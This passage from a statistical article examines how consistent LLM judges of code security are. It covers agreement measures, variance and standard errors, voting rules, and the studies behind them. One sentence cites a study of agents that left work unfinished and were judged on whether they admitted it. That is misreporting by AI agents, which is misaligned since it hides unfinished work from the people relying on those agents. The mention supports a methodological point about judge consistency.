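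| Chance that a second call repeats a "vulnerable" verdict | 96% | 33% |

In both sets, the judge's verdicts are inconsistent on ten functions, and each time one of the five calls differs from the other four. Raw agreement is therefore 96% for both sets. But 97% of all verdicts on the second set are "safe", so two verdicts drawn at random from that set would match 94% of the time, which is barely below the observed 96%.

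Statisticians sometimes treat this drop as a defect of kappa. Here it points to a real problem, because 10 of the 15 "vulnerable" verdicts came from functions that the judge flagged only once. The last row of the table shows this more directly. It is called positive agreement, and its formula is

Σ *v*(*v* − 1) / ((*k* − 1) Σ *v*),

with both sums over all items.

Positive agreement also works for findings, which have no natural list of "safe" items to count. Of the 161 unlisted findings in the Snyk benchmark, Tal and colleagues saw 80 in one run, 24 in two, 23 in three, 12 in four and 22 in all five, which gives a positive agreement of 54%. So if a developer sees one of these findings in a scan, another scan by the same model has a slightly better than even chance of repeating it. The 54% is far higher than the share of findings that appeared in every run (14%) because positive agreement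 counts a finding once for each run that reports it.

Real labels show the same effect on kappa. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports 91.6% agreement but a kappa of only 0.36 on whether a paper's data repository was available. On whether a paper cited its data, agreement was lower (68.7%) but kappa was higher (0.49).

One alternative, Gwet's AC1, sets chance agreement *Pₑ* to 2*q*(1 − *q*) for two outcomes, where *q* is the overall share of "vulnerable" verdicts. *Pₑ* is therefore small when flaws are rare, and the rare-flaw set would score 0.96. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), whose verdicts are also lopsided, reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1. For security judging, AC1 alone would hide the unstable alarms, so positive agreement is the better measure to report with kappa.

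### The error in a measured vulnerability rate

The vulnerability rate is the share of programs that the judge flags. Its standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate the researcher is trying to estimate. About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the rate being estimated.

Let *pᵢ* be the chance that a single call flags item *i*. Over *k* independent calls, the share of "vulnerable" verdicts on that item varies around *pᵢ* with variance *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)/*k*. The items also differ from one another, so *pᵢ* itself has a variance, Var(*p*), across the population from which the researcher drew them. The two variances add up, and averaging over *n* items divides both by *n*:

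Var(rate) = Var(*p*)/*n* + mean[*p*(1 − *p*)]/(*nk*).

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) derives the same split for benchmark questions in general. More calls per item reduce only the second term, while more items reduce both.

Take 100 programs, of which the judge flags 70 with probability 0.1 and 30 with probability 0.8. The average is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31, so the expected vulnerability rate is 31%. The two variances are

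Var(*p*) = 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.8² − 0.31² = 0.1029

mean[*p*(1 − *p*)] = 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.111.

With one call per program, the standard error is √((0.1029 + 0.111)/100), or 4.6 percentage points. The table gives the standard errors for other designs, assuming any extra programs come in the same mix.

| Design | Total calls | Error for the wider population | Error for these programs only |
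|---|---|---|---|
| 100 programs, one call each | 100 | 4.6 points | 3.3 points |
| 100 programs, five calls each | 500 | 3.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 100 programs, unlimited calls | – | 3.2 points | 0 |
| 500 programs, one call each | 500 | 2.1 points | 1.5 points |

Calling a model once on each of 500 programs gives a much better estimate of how often it writes insecure code in general than calling it five times on each of 100 programs. With 100 programs, even unlimited repetition cannot bring the error below 3.2 points, because another 100 programs would contain a different mix of easy and hard cases.

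In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compared such plans on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for new questions first and then for new prompt wordings. The comparison leaves out the cost of creating items. If each new program needs an expert's label, five more calls to the judge may be far cheaper than one more program.

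The last column of the table applies when the 100 programs are a fixed benchmark and the aim is only to estimate the judge's average rate on them. Differences between programs then add no variance, which leaves mean[*p*(1 − *p*)]/(*nk*). The earlier figure of 2.3 points for 400 programs includes only this sampling error. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes this "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy", which covers the wider population of questions. It notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

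One call per item cannot show how much of the variance comes from rerunning the judge. In the example, one call per program would flag about 31 of the 100, and the usual formula √(0.31 × 0.69 / 100) correctly gives a standard error of 4.6 points for the wider population. But the result would look the same if the judge always flagged the same 31 programs and never flagged the other 69, and then a rerun would change nothing. In a real case from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but their answers to the same question were more consistent on one task than on the other.

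A common mistake is to pool all the calls and treat the 500 verdicts from 100 programs as independent, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points when it should be 3.5. The estimated variance is too small by a factor called the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, gives this factor as 1 + ρ(*k* − 1), where ρ is the intraclass correlation and *k* is the number of calls per program. Here ρ is 0.1029 / 0.2139 = 0.48, so the design effect for five calls is 2.9. The 500 verdicts give about as much information about the wider population as single verdicts on 171 different programs.

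Miller advises against lowering the temperature to 0 to remove the second term. Suppose that at temperature 0 the judge always gives its more likely verdict, so it flags all 30 of the risky programs and none of the other 70. Repeated calls then agree perfectly, but Var(*p*) doubles to 0.21, and the standard error for the wider population is 4.6 points however many calls the researcher makes. The expected rate also moves, from 31% to 30%. This shift is small only because of the numbers chosen, and in one of Miller's examples the average score moves from 67% to 75%.

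Reading the token probabilities, as Tan and colleagues did, avoids the problem when the judge answers without reasoning first. One call per program then reduces the error in the example to its minimum of 3.2 points.

### What The Coin Flip Judge? measured

Five calls per item are enough to estimate an average, but they give little evidence of how many calls an individual verdict needs before it settles. Yagubyan (2026) studied this in *The Coin Flip Judge?* with 50 calls per item. The 29 tasks covered ten categories, including writing, mathematics, ethics and coding. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each wrote a response for each task, and a judge picked the better one or declared a tie. The judges were two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, at temperature 1. They also scored each response separately from 1 to 10, again 50 times.

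The mean flip rate was 13.3% for one judge and 13.9% for the other, or 13.6% overall. The medians were lower, at 4% and 6%, because each judge's verdicts rarely changed on most tasks but changed often on a few. Eight of the 29 tasks had a flip rate above 20% for each judge. The highest was 56%, on a reasoning task where the most common verdict, a tie, came up in 44% of calls. Yagubyan describes this rate as worse than a fair coin, but there were three possible verdicts, and picking among them at random would give a flip rate of about 67%.

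Yagubyan also writes that about one in seven evaluations would change on a rerun. This claim treats the flip rate as the chance that two calls disagree, but the per-task figures in the appendix imply that two single calls would disagree at least 18% of the time.

To find out how many calls a majority vote needs, Yagubyan repeatedly drew *K* of the 50 calls at random and checked whether their majority matched the majority of all 50.

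| Tasks | Calls for a 90% match | Calls for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with a mean flip rate below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with a mean flip rate of 10% or more | 15 | More than 50 |

A single call matched 86.6% of the time, and the abstract reports that 11 calls give a 95% match on average. On high-variance tasks, according to the table, 15 calls give only a 90% match, and even 50 are too few for 95%. The abstract's wording, "rising to 15 for high-variance questions", suggests that 15 calls would reach 95% on those tasks, but the table is more plausible. If a judge splits 60 to 40 on an item, it takes about 65 independent calls for the majority vote to match the judge's more frequent answer 95% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini was more evenly split than that on four tasks.

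The average of 11 calls is therefore a poor rule for any particular item. It combines tasks that needed almost no repetition with tasks that 50 calls did not settle. (The paper has another small discrepancy. Its main table gives eight and ten tasks with no flips at all, while the appendix lists 11 and 14.)

Some of the flips may come from the order of the responses rather than randomness in the model. Yagubyan shuffled the two responses between calls, and GPT-4o-mini tended to prefer whichever came first. At temperature 0, with ten calls per task, the mean flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The separate scores from 1 to 10 had intraclass correlations of 0.58 and 0.77, so 42% and 23% of their variance was noise. A single score had a margin of error of about ±1.2 points, while the average gap between the two responses was under 0.4.

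These results don't come from security tasks. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good responses that were close in quality, whereas many functions are plainly safe or plainly flawed. The study also didn't compare any verdict with a correct answer. Yagubyan calls the 13.6% of verdicts that would differ from the majority "incorrect outcomes", but a minority verdict may be right, and matching the 50-call majority shows only that the vote has stabilized.

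Studies of other judges report very different figures. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 read 774 records of agents that had left work unfinished and decide whether each agent had admitted it. Over eight calls per record, the mean flip rate was about 2.3%, and 91% of records got the same verdict every time. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), which compared models' answers to general prompts, found that a rerun changed a fifth of the individual verdicts but moved the overall score by only about a point. These studies used different tasks as well as different judges, so neither figure can replace a measurement on the security items being judged.

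### Separating runs, wording, judges and items

Repeating one prompt with one judge measures only one source of variation. Yagubyan's two judges preferred the same response on 22 of 29 tasks, a kappa of 0.51. Switching to a second prompt changed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases. That prompt was worded differently and also told the judge to think step by step, so the test cannot separate the effect of wording from the effect of reasoning.

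A crossed design, in which every judge rates every item several times with each wording, separates run-to-run variance from differences between items, judges and wordings. With 100 functions, three wordings, three judges and three calls per combination, that takes 2,700 calls. The wordings should have the same meaning and answer format, and either all or none of them should include a request for reasoning.

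Each source of variation then leaves its own pattern in the data:

- If calls with the same item, wording and judge disagree, the cause is run-to-run variation.
- If one wording yields more "vulnerable" verdicts across all items, the wording has an overall effect. If it changes verdicts on some items only, wording and item interact.
- If one judge flags more code than the others across the board, it is stricter. If the judges flag different functions, judge and item interact.
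- Differences that remain after averaging over wordings, judges and calls belong to the items.

Statistical software can estimate all of these variances together with a mixed-effects model, which treats each source as a separate random contribution to the verdict. Messing uses such a model to predict the error of other designs. For *n* items, *W* wordings, *J* judges and *k* calls, and leaving out temperature, the formula is

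Var(rate) = σ²(item)/*n* + σ²(wording)/*W* + σ²(judge)/*J* + σ²(item × wording)/(*nW*) + σ²(item × judge)/(*nJ*) + σ²(wording × judge)/(*WJ*) + σ²(rest)/(*nWJ*) + σ²(run)/(*nWJk*).

Run-to-run variance is divided by the total number of calls, so it shrinks fastest. The terms for wording and judge do not contain *n*, so adding items does not reduce them.

Messing applied this to 141 responses from a safety benchmark that covers subjects such as violent crime and self-harm. Differences in strictness between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average, and their disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Run-to-run noise and the overall effect of wording each accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings and eight repeated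 calls would cut it by only about 5% more, at 120 times the cost.

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration. They scored 200 items per measure ten times with GPT-4o mini at temperature 0, and compared three judge models on samples of the same size. The standard deviation across judges was two to four times that across one judge's repeated scores. Neither study tested judges on code, and the balance could differ for security, where a judge can check a specific claim about what the code does. A small pilot on the actual items would show whether it does.

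If the aim is to rank code-writing models, the design also needs to show whether a judge is harsher on one model's code than on another's. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated this effect from 350,000 judgements of general answers. When a single judge scores each answer from 0 to 5, its bias towards some models limits how reliable the ranking can be, however many items it scores. This limit depends heavily on which judges are candidates. For MT-Bench, a set of general questions, the maximum reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.60 when the candidates included a deliberately weak judge and 0.80 when they were six current judges.

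The code can also vary, as it does between the rounds of SecCodeBench-V2. Storing the programs and judging each one several times separates variation in the code from variation in the judging. *The Stability Trap* (2026) calculates agreement separately for each pairing of judge and generator before averaging, so that differences between generators do not count as instability in the judge.

### What to publish

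The most useful data to publish are the numbers of "vulnerable", "safe" and unusable answers for each item, listed separately for each judge and wording. Anyone can calculate all the statistics above from these counts, including ones the researchers left out. If an item has a true label, it should be listed with the counts, because verdicts may be steadier on safe items than on flawed ones.

The results have to include the number of calls *k*, the exact model version, the full prompt, the reasoning setting and the temperature. A repeatability figure applies only to those settings. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 11 judges on student essays and found that setting the temperature to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated scores. The average scores hardly changed, so judges that were too harsh or too lenient stayed that way.

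The simplest sound way to calculate the confidence interval is a bootstrap that resamples whole items. A program draws 100 items at random from a benchmark of 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all *k* verdicts for each item it draws. It calculates the vulnerability rate, repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, offers this as resampling by cluster. If two code-writing models worked on the same tasks, the program should draw tasks and keep both models' results together, since Miller shows that comparing the models task by task usually reduces the error.

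When items are related, it is better to resample whole projects or batches than single items. Functions from the same project resemble each other, and in the Pillow experiment the verdicts that changed between runs were concentrated in a few batches. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error three times as large on one reading test. Intervals from resampling groups become unreliable when there are few groups, and *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the ordinary interval of "plus or minus two standard errors" also fails on small test sets and recommends Bayesian intervals for them.

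A fixed benchmark needs a different interval, which leaves the items alone and counts only the variation between calls. Its standard error is

√(Σ *v*(*k* − *v*) / (*k*²(*k* − 1))) / *n*.

That gives 6 points for the six functions at the start of this section and 17 points for the wider population. Both figures are legitimate, so anyone publishing the interval has to state which one it is.

Anand checked 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had run more than once. When Anand first made repeated calls, 99.8% of the repeats came back as exact copies of an earlier response, because the service that passed requests to the models was storing and reusing their answers. This made run-to-run variance appear to be zero. Anand noticed the problem because each response carries an identifier, and the copies had the same identifiers as the earlier responses.

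## Rules for combining several verdicts

Suppose a judge reads one function five times and answers "vulnerable" three times and "safe" twice. A developer still needs one answer, and it depends on the rule for combining the verdicts. The common rules count the "vulnerable" votes:

- Under an any-positive rule, one vote is enough to flag the function.
- Under majority vote, more than half of the calls have to flag it.
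- Under unanimity, every call has to flag it.
- An *m*-of-*k* rule requires at least *m* votes from *k* calls. With five calls, any positive is 1 of 5, majority is 3 of 5 and unanimity is 5 of 5.

The any-positive and majority rules would flag this function, while the unanimity rule would pass it. Some papers use "unanimous" for the opposite requirement, that every judge must approve the code. A single objection then rejects the code, so this is an any-positive rule for catching flaws.

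### Five independent calls

If each call flags an item with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least *m* of *k* calls flag it is

P(at least *m* of *k*) = Σ C(*k*, *j*) *q*ʲ (1 − *q*)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *m* to *k*,

where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* calls out of *k*. Setting *q* to the judge's recall gives the recall of the rule, and setting it to the false-positive rate gives the rule's false-positive rate. The table does this for the judge with recall 0.7 and false-positive rate 0.2, and applies the results to 1,000 functions of which 50 are vulnerable.

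| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Missed flaws | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 0.70 | 0.20 | 16% | 15 | 190 |
| 1 of 5 (any positive) | 0.998 | 0.67 | 7% | 0.1 | 639 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 16% | 1.5 | 250 |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 0.84 | 0.06 | 43% | 8 | 55 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.53 | 0.007 | 81% | 24 | 6 |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 0.17 | 0.0003 | 97% | 42 | 0.3 |

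Majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single call, because the judge is right more than half the time on both flawed and safe functions. Each of the other rules reduces one kind of error and increases the other. These figures are a best case because they assume that every flawed function is equally easy to catch and that the calls are independent, whereas repeated calls to one judge share many of their errors.

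### What a missed flaw costs

Lowering the threshold from a majority to 2 of 5 verdicts catches 6.6 more flaws per 1,000 functions and adds 195 false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if one missed flaw is at least as bad as about 29 false alarms. Repeating this calculation for every pair of neighbouring rules shows which rule is best, depending on how bad a missed flaw is relative to a false alarm.

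| Cost of a missed flaw, in false alarms | Cheapest rule |
|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.3 to 3 | 4 of 5 |
| 3 to 29 | 3 of 5 |
| 29 to 275 | 2 of 5 |
| Over 275 | 1 of 5 |

These limits depend on how common flaws are. If half the functions were vulnerable, these limits would all be 19 times lower, and the best rule would be to flag a function after any positive verdict once missing a flaw was more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. A rule chosen on a balanced test set will therefore raise too many alarms on ordinary code.

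The votes can also give the probability that each function has a flaw. A "vulnerable" vote multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, and a "safe" vote multiplies them by 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. Starting from odds of 1 to 19, three "vulnerable" and two "safe" votes give a 24% chance of a real flaw, and four against one give 75%. A majority verdict would label both functions vulnerable, so a reviewer with limited time would do better with a list sorted by the number of "vulnerable" votes.

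Papers on vulnerability detection often defend rules that flag code readily by arguing that missed flaws do more harm than false alarms, without saying how much more. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) combines three models, one each for a function's source text, its syntax tree and a graph of its possible execution paths. A 2-of-3 vote scored 0.75 on accuracy, precision, recall and F1, about 2% better than the source-text model alone. The paper prefers a hybrid rule, again because missed flaws do more harm. This rule flags a function if the source-text model does or if both of the others do, and it scored about 5% better than the source-text model on all four measures.

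The hybrid rule keeps every alarm that the source-text model raises, so it can't lower that model's false-positive rate, although the paper credits it with better control of false alarms. Precision can rise only if the added alarms are correct more often than the existing ones.

In *MultiVer*, Rajan (2026) makes the same argument about costs for a system of four agents, one each for security, correctness, performance and style. The system flags a function if either the security agent or the correctness agent raises a warning. On 202 Python functions, 100 vulnerable and 102 patched, its recall was 82.7%, higher than that of a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the same benchmark, and its false-positive rate was 85.0%.

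It therefore flagged patched functions slightly more often than flawed ones. Its precision was 48.8%, whereas flagging all 202 functions would have given 49.5% precision and perfect recall. A weighted vote among the agents lowered recall to 37.7% and the false-positive rate to 35.3%, which is still barely better than chance. Changing the threshold does not help when a single call is equally likely to flag flawed and safe code, because under the formula above, any rule that combines such calls is also equally likely to flag either.

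### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) popularized majority voting over a model's answers with self-consistency, a method for reasoning problems that they introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to reason in writing, sampled many responses to the same question, and took the most common final answer without comparing the reasoning. One example asks how far Henry cycled between his two stops on a 60-mile trip, if he stopped after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. When the model always took the most probable token, it left out the second stop and answered 40. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways.

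The accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 samples per question. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with five or ten samples, which give most of the benefit. Weighting each answer by the probability the model assigned to it did no better than counting all answers equally.

The improvement comes from voting, because sampling alone can make answers worse. On another set of maths questions, a smaller model scored 23.6% when it always took the most probable token and 19.7% on average with one sampled response. Voting over five sampled responses raised the score to 24.9%.

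Wang and colleagues suggest that voting helps because correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. This works well when the answer is a number. But a security verdict usually has only two values, so all mistaken reasoning about a flawed function that reaches a verdict gives the same wrong answer, "safe". Their results on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, fit this concern. Voting improved all five models by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points, but each gained less than on GSM8K. None of their tests involved code security.

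The vote estimates the model's most likely answer (*Strategic Self-Consistency*, 2026). More samples make that estimate more reliable, but the most likely answer can still be wrong.

### When a majority discards real flaws

Majority voting lowers the chance of detecting a flaw that the judge catches in less than half of its calls. At a detection rate of 40%, a majority of five flags the flaw 32% of the time. For the kernel flaw that o3 found in 8% of Heelan's runs, a majority of five would flag it only 0.5% of the time, while an any-positive rule, which needs just one call to report the flaw, would catch it 34% of the time. With 25 calls, the any-positive rule would catch it 88% of the time and a majority almost never would.

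The any-positive rule picks up rare mistakes as readily as rare correct findings. By Heelan's count, o3 raised a false alarm in about 28 of 100 runs, so five runs would include at least one false alarm about 81% of the time. The rule is useful if a quick check, such as an exploit test, can then separate real findings from false ones. Otherwise, somebody has to read all the findings.

### Scores and vulnerability rates

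If the judge gives scores from 0 to 100, the evaluator can take their mean or median. With an odd number of calls, comparing the median with a cut-off gives the same verdict as turning each score into a vote and taking the majority. The mean can give a different verdict. Scores of 20, 30, 40, 95 and 95 have a median of 40 and a mean of 56, so with a cut-off of 50 only the mean flags the code. The mean suits a judge that seldom notices a flaw but gives a very high score when it does, though it is more sensitive to a single absurd score.

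A researcher who wants to know how often a model writes insecure code may not need a verdict on each program. In the earlier example of 100 programs, the judge flags 70 with probability 0.1 and 30 with probability 0.8. Averaging all the votes gives an expected vulnerability rate of 31%, however many calls the researcher makes. Combining five calls into one verdict per program gives an expected rate of 29% under majority vote, 59% under the any-positive rule and 10% under unanimity. Vulnerability rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same rule and the same number of calls.

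The 31% average is the rate at which single calls flag these programs, including false alarms, so it is not necessarily closer to the true rate.

### Lists of findings

A judge that scans a whole project returns a list of findings whose length and wording may differ from run to run. Before counting votes, the evaluator has to decide which findings describe the same flaw. Evaluators usually match findings by type, file and line, as Tal and colleagues did for their unlisted findings.

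Exact matching counts some single flaws as two. In the first version of `find_user`, the function builds the unsafe query on line 2 and runs it on line 3, and a judge could reasonably report either line. If two runs out of five report line 2 and two report line 3, neither finding has a majority, even though four runs found the injection. Flaw types cause the same problem, since one run may report CWE-89 and another CWE-74, the broader category for injection flaws. Matching within the same function, or within a few lines, solves most of these cases but can merge two separate flaws that are close together. With either method, a person should check a sample of the matches.

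After findings are matched, the rule works as it does for verdicts. In the Snyk benchmark, requiring a finding to appear in three of five runs would have cut the unlisted findings from 161 to 57 and kept at least 134 of the 158 listed ones. Some of the discarded findings may have been real flaws missing from the list. For the ten Pillow scans, Wu and colleagues calculate that three runs recover 75.8% of the any-positive list and five runs recover 85.7%, so each additional run adds less than the one before.

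Counting how many runs report a finding also treats each run that omits it as a vote for "safe", which is misleading if the judge is an agent that never opened the file. One solution is to pool the findings from all runs and then ask the judge about each one separately, several times, naming its type and location. Every finding then gets the same number of explicit votes, and the evaluator can apply a stricter rule to them. This second stage also produces errors. Galea Curmi and Wilde saw models reject hundreds of their own real findings.

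### Ties, refusals and unreadable answers

An odd number of calls prevents ties only if every call returns a usable verdict. Suppose five calls return two "vulnerable" verdicts, one "safe" and two refusals. "Vulnerable" has a majority of the three usable verdicts but not of the five calls. If the rule requires a majority of all calls, the function gets no verdict, which is an abstention. Either rule is defensible, but the evaluator should choose one before seeing the results.

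Counting refusals as "safe" is the worst option, because a judge may refuse when the code looks like an attack. Asking again often fixes an answer in the wrong format but will probably help less with a refusal. For software that is about to ship, it makes sense to send unresolved functions to a person. A benchmark needs to report abstentions in their own column, because leaving out the hardest items makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

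At a later stage, the IBM system that scanned Pillow tries to trigger each suspected bug by running the program. If it can't build a working environment for the test, it records the bug as untested rather than as impossible to exploit.

### Stopping early

A majority vote of five calls is settled once three agree, so any remaining calls can't change the verdict. If each call gives the more common verdict with probability 0.9, the vote is settled after three calls 73% of the time, after four 22% of the time, and after five 5% of the time, for an average of 3.3 calls. If both verdicts are equally likely, the average is 4.1.

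Any-positive voting can stop at the first "vulnerable" verdict, and unanimity can stop at the first "safe" one. With the example judge and 5% of functions vulnerable, majority voting averages 3.6 calls per function, any-positive voting 3.3 and unanimity 1.3. Unanimity needs so few calls because most functions are safe and the judge usually returns "safe" for them on the first call.

An evaluator can make even fewer calls by accepting a small risk that the remaining ones would have changed the result. In *Let's Sample Step by Step*, Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023) calculate after each sample the probability that the leading answer is the one the model gives most often, and stop when it exceeds 95%. For a yes-or-no verdict, their formula stops after four calls if all four agree, and after seven if one disagrees. On reasoning tasks with GPT-3.5, the method used an average of ten samples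 instead of 40, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.2%.

*Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024) draws samples in small groups and can stop after any group, up to a fixed maximum. In *CGES*, Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025) also use the model's confidence in each answer. Across five reasoning benchmarks, they reduced the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7 while keeping accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of full voting. They also note that a plain vote fails when the correct answer is infrequent, and stopping the vote sooner does not fix this.

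Early stopping also distorts repeatability statistics, because the number of calls depends on the verdicts. If an any-positive rule stops at the first "vulnerable" verdict, every flagged item ends with one such verdict, no matter how often the judge would have flagged it again. An evaluator who also needs a flip rate should make all the calls on a random sample of items.

### Tests of voting over repeated calls

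Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) compared a vote with single calls in *Rating Roulette*, although their task was to decide whether a summary is consistent with its source article. They ran three open-weight judges three times each with the same prompt and settings, and once more with sampling turned off. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries, so guessing would score 50%.

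| Judge | Single run, average | Majority of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Voting improved all three judges by 1.2 to 2.5 points. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the vote also beat the best of the three single runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning sampling off hurts accuracy, but the evidence is weak because the drops of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the typical variation between single runs.

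The gains are much smaller than the formula for independent calls predicts. If DeepSeek's three runs had been independent, with the same accuracy on every summary, a majority vote would have scored about 78%.

The security agent in *MultiVer* calls Claude Opus 4.5 three times and takes the majority verdict. One call uses extended thinking (Anthropic's name for built-in reasoning) at temperature 1, and the other two run without it at temperatures 0.7 and 0.9. Rajan writes that this reduces variance on ambiguous cases, at an extra cost of about $0.26 per function. The experiments remove other parts of the system one at a time but always keep the vote, so they don't show whether it helped. The vote also isn't plain repetition, because the three calls have different settings, and the two calls without extended thinking can outvote the one that has it.

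### Votes from different judges

Several studies combine verdicts from different models, one per model. In *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities*, Zibaeirad (2025) asked ten older open-weight models about flawed and patched Linux kernel code and varied the share of models that had to agree from 30% to 80%. Higher thresholds generally improved verdicts on patched code and slightly worsened verdicts on flawed code, as the formula would suggest.

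At a threshold of 70%, the panel recognised 179 flawed pieces of code and correctly passed 136 patched ones, while its average member recognised 204 and correctly passed 102. In total, the panel gave 315 correct verdicts, only 9 more than the average member's 306. When the question named the known flaw, the panel gave 292 correct verdicts and the average member gave 301. Zibaeirad reports a 10–12% improvement in accuracy over the average member, but these counts show no such improvement at the 70% threshold.

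The panel also missed a flaw in the kernel's file-system code that let an attacker tie up the processor. Only two of the ten models recognised it, short of the 60% threshold. A 20% threshold would have caught it but also let through many more false alarms, because some of these models called almost everything vulnerable. Llama 3 8B, for example, recognised 286 flawed pieces of code but correctly passed only 17 patched ones.

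Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested the rule that every judge must approve. Their judges decided whether a generated SQL query correctly answered a request, not whether it was secure. Fifteen open-weight models each wrote queries for 82 requests, and a query counted as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten databases. Each of the six best models then judged all 492 queries the six had written, at temperature 0, and the researchers evaluated every possible panel of one to six judges.

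A panel accepts a query only if every judge does, so adding a judge can only make it stricter. Single judges varied widely, and some accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best panels of two or three accepted slightly fewer wrong queries and still accepted nearly all the correct ones. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones.

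The choice of judges mattered as well as their number. CodeLlama 34B, for example, could hardly tell its own correct queries from its wrong ones. The estimates of wrong acceptances are probably rough, because five of the six models answered almost every request correctly, leaving few wrong queries to judge. Ullah and Serwadda argue that majority voting could amplify errors the judges share, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

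### Votes across reworded prompts

An evaluator can also ask the same judge the same question in different words. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took existing prompts for judging dialogue, answers and summaries and wrote four rewordings of each with the same meaning. They ran five models close to temperature 0, combined the scores from the five wordings in several ways, and compared the results with human ratings. The table gives the correlation with those ratings on three test sets.

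| Test set | Most common score | Average score | Score with over half the votes, other items dropped | Score with over half the votes, otherwise the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Subasic and colleagues recommend requiring more than half the votes, a rule that has the highest correlation on every set. But it drops every item on which no score gets a majority, which was about 41% of items on tasks with graded scores. When those items are put back with their average score, the rule does worse than plain averaging on two of the three sets. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from leaving out difficult items.

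For yes-or-no tasks, the original prompt gave the same verdict as the vote in 94.7% of cases, and the paper advises against making extra calls for them. That advice may not apply to security. Different wordings of the prompt agreed only slightly more than chance on the yes-or-no tasks (Fleiss' kappa of 0.21), so the high match may partly reflect one answer being much more common than the other, and may hide disagreement about the alarms.

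To save calls on graded tasks, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict when the original prompt's score will match the vote. They estimate that it reduces the average number of calls from five to about two, but their calculation applies the classifier's success rate on stable items to all items. On graded tasks, where fewer than half the items are stable, the same success rates imply an average of about three calls.

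They did not compare rewording with repeating one prompt the same number of times, and they acknowledge that part of the benefit may come from repetition alone. Wang and colleagues made a related comparison on GSM8K with LaMDA-137B, an older Google model that scored 17.1% with a single answer. Voting over 40 orderings of the prompt's worked examples raised the score to 19.2%, while voting over 40 sampled responses to one prompt raised it to 27.7%. With the reordered prompts, the model always chose the most probable token, so its reasoning had less chance to vary. A fair test on security verdicts would give both methods the same number of calls and the same temperature.

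## Errors that repeated calls share

The usual argument for majority voting rests on the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that votes between two answers, one of them correct. The competence premise is that every voter has the same chance of being right, and that it is above one half. The independence premise is that whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. If both premises hold, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. If every voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

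Repeated calls satisfy the independence premise for any one item, because no call sees another's answer and each is a new draw with the same chance of giving the right verdict. But all the draws come from the same judge, whose chance of being right varies from item to item. The table shows how often a majority vote would be right on three items.

| Chance that one call is right | 1 call | 5 calls | 25 calls |
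|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 99% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 59% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 6% | 0.04% |
| Average of the three | 55% | 55% | 56% |

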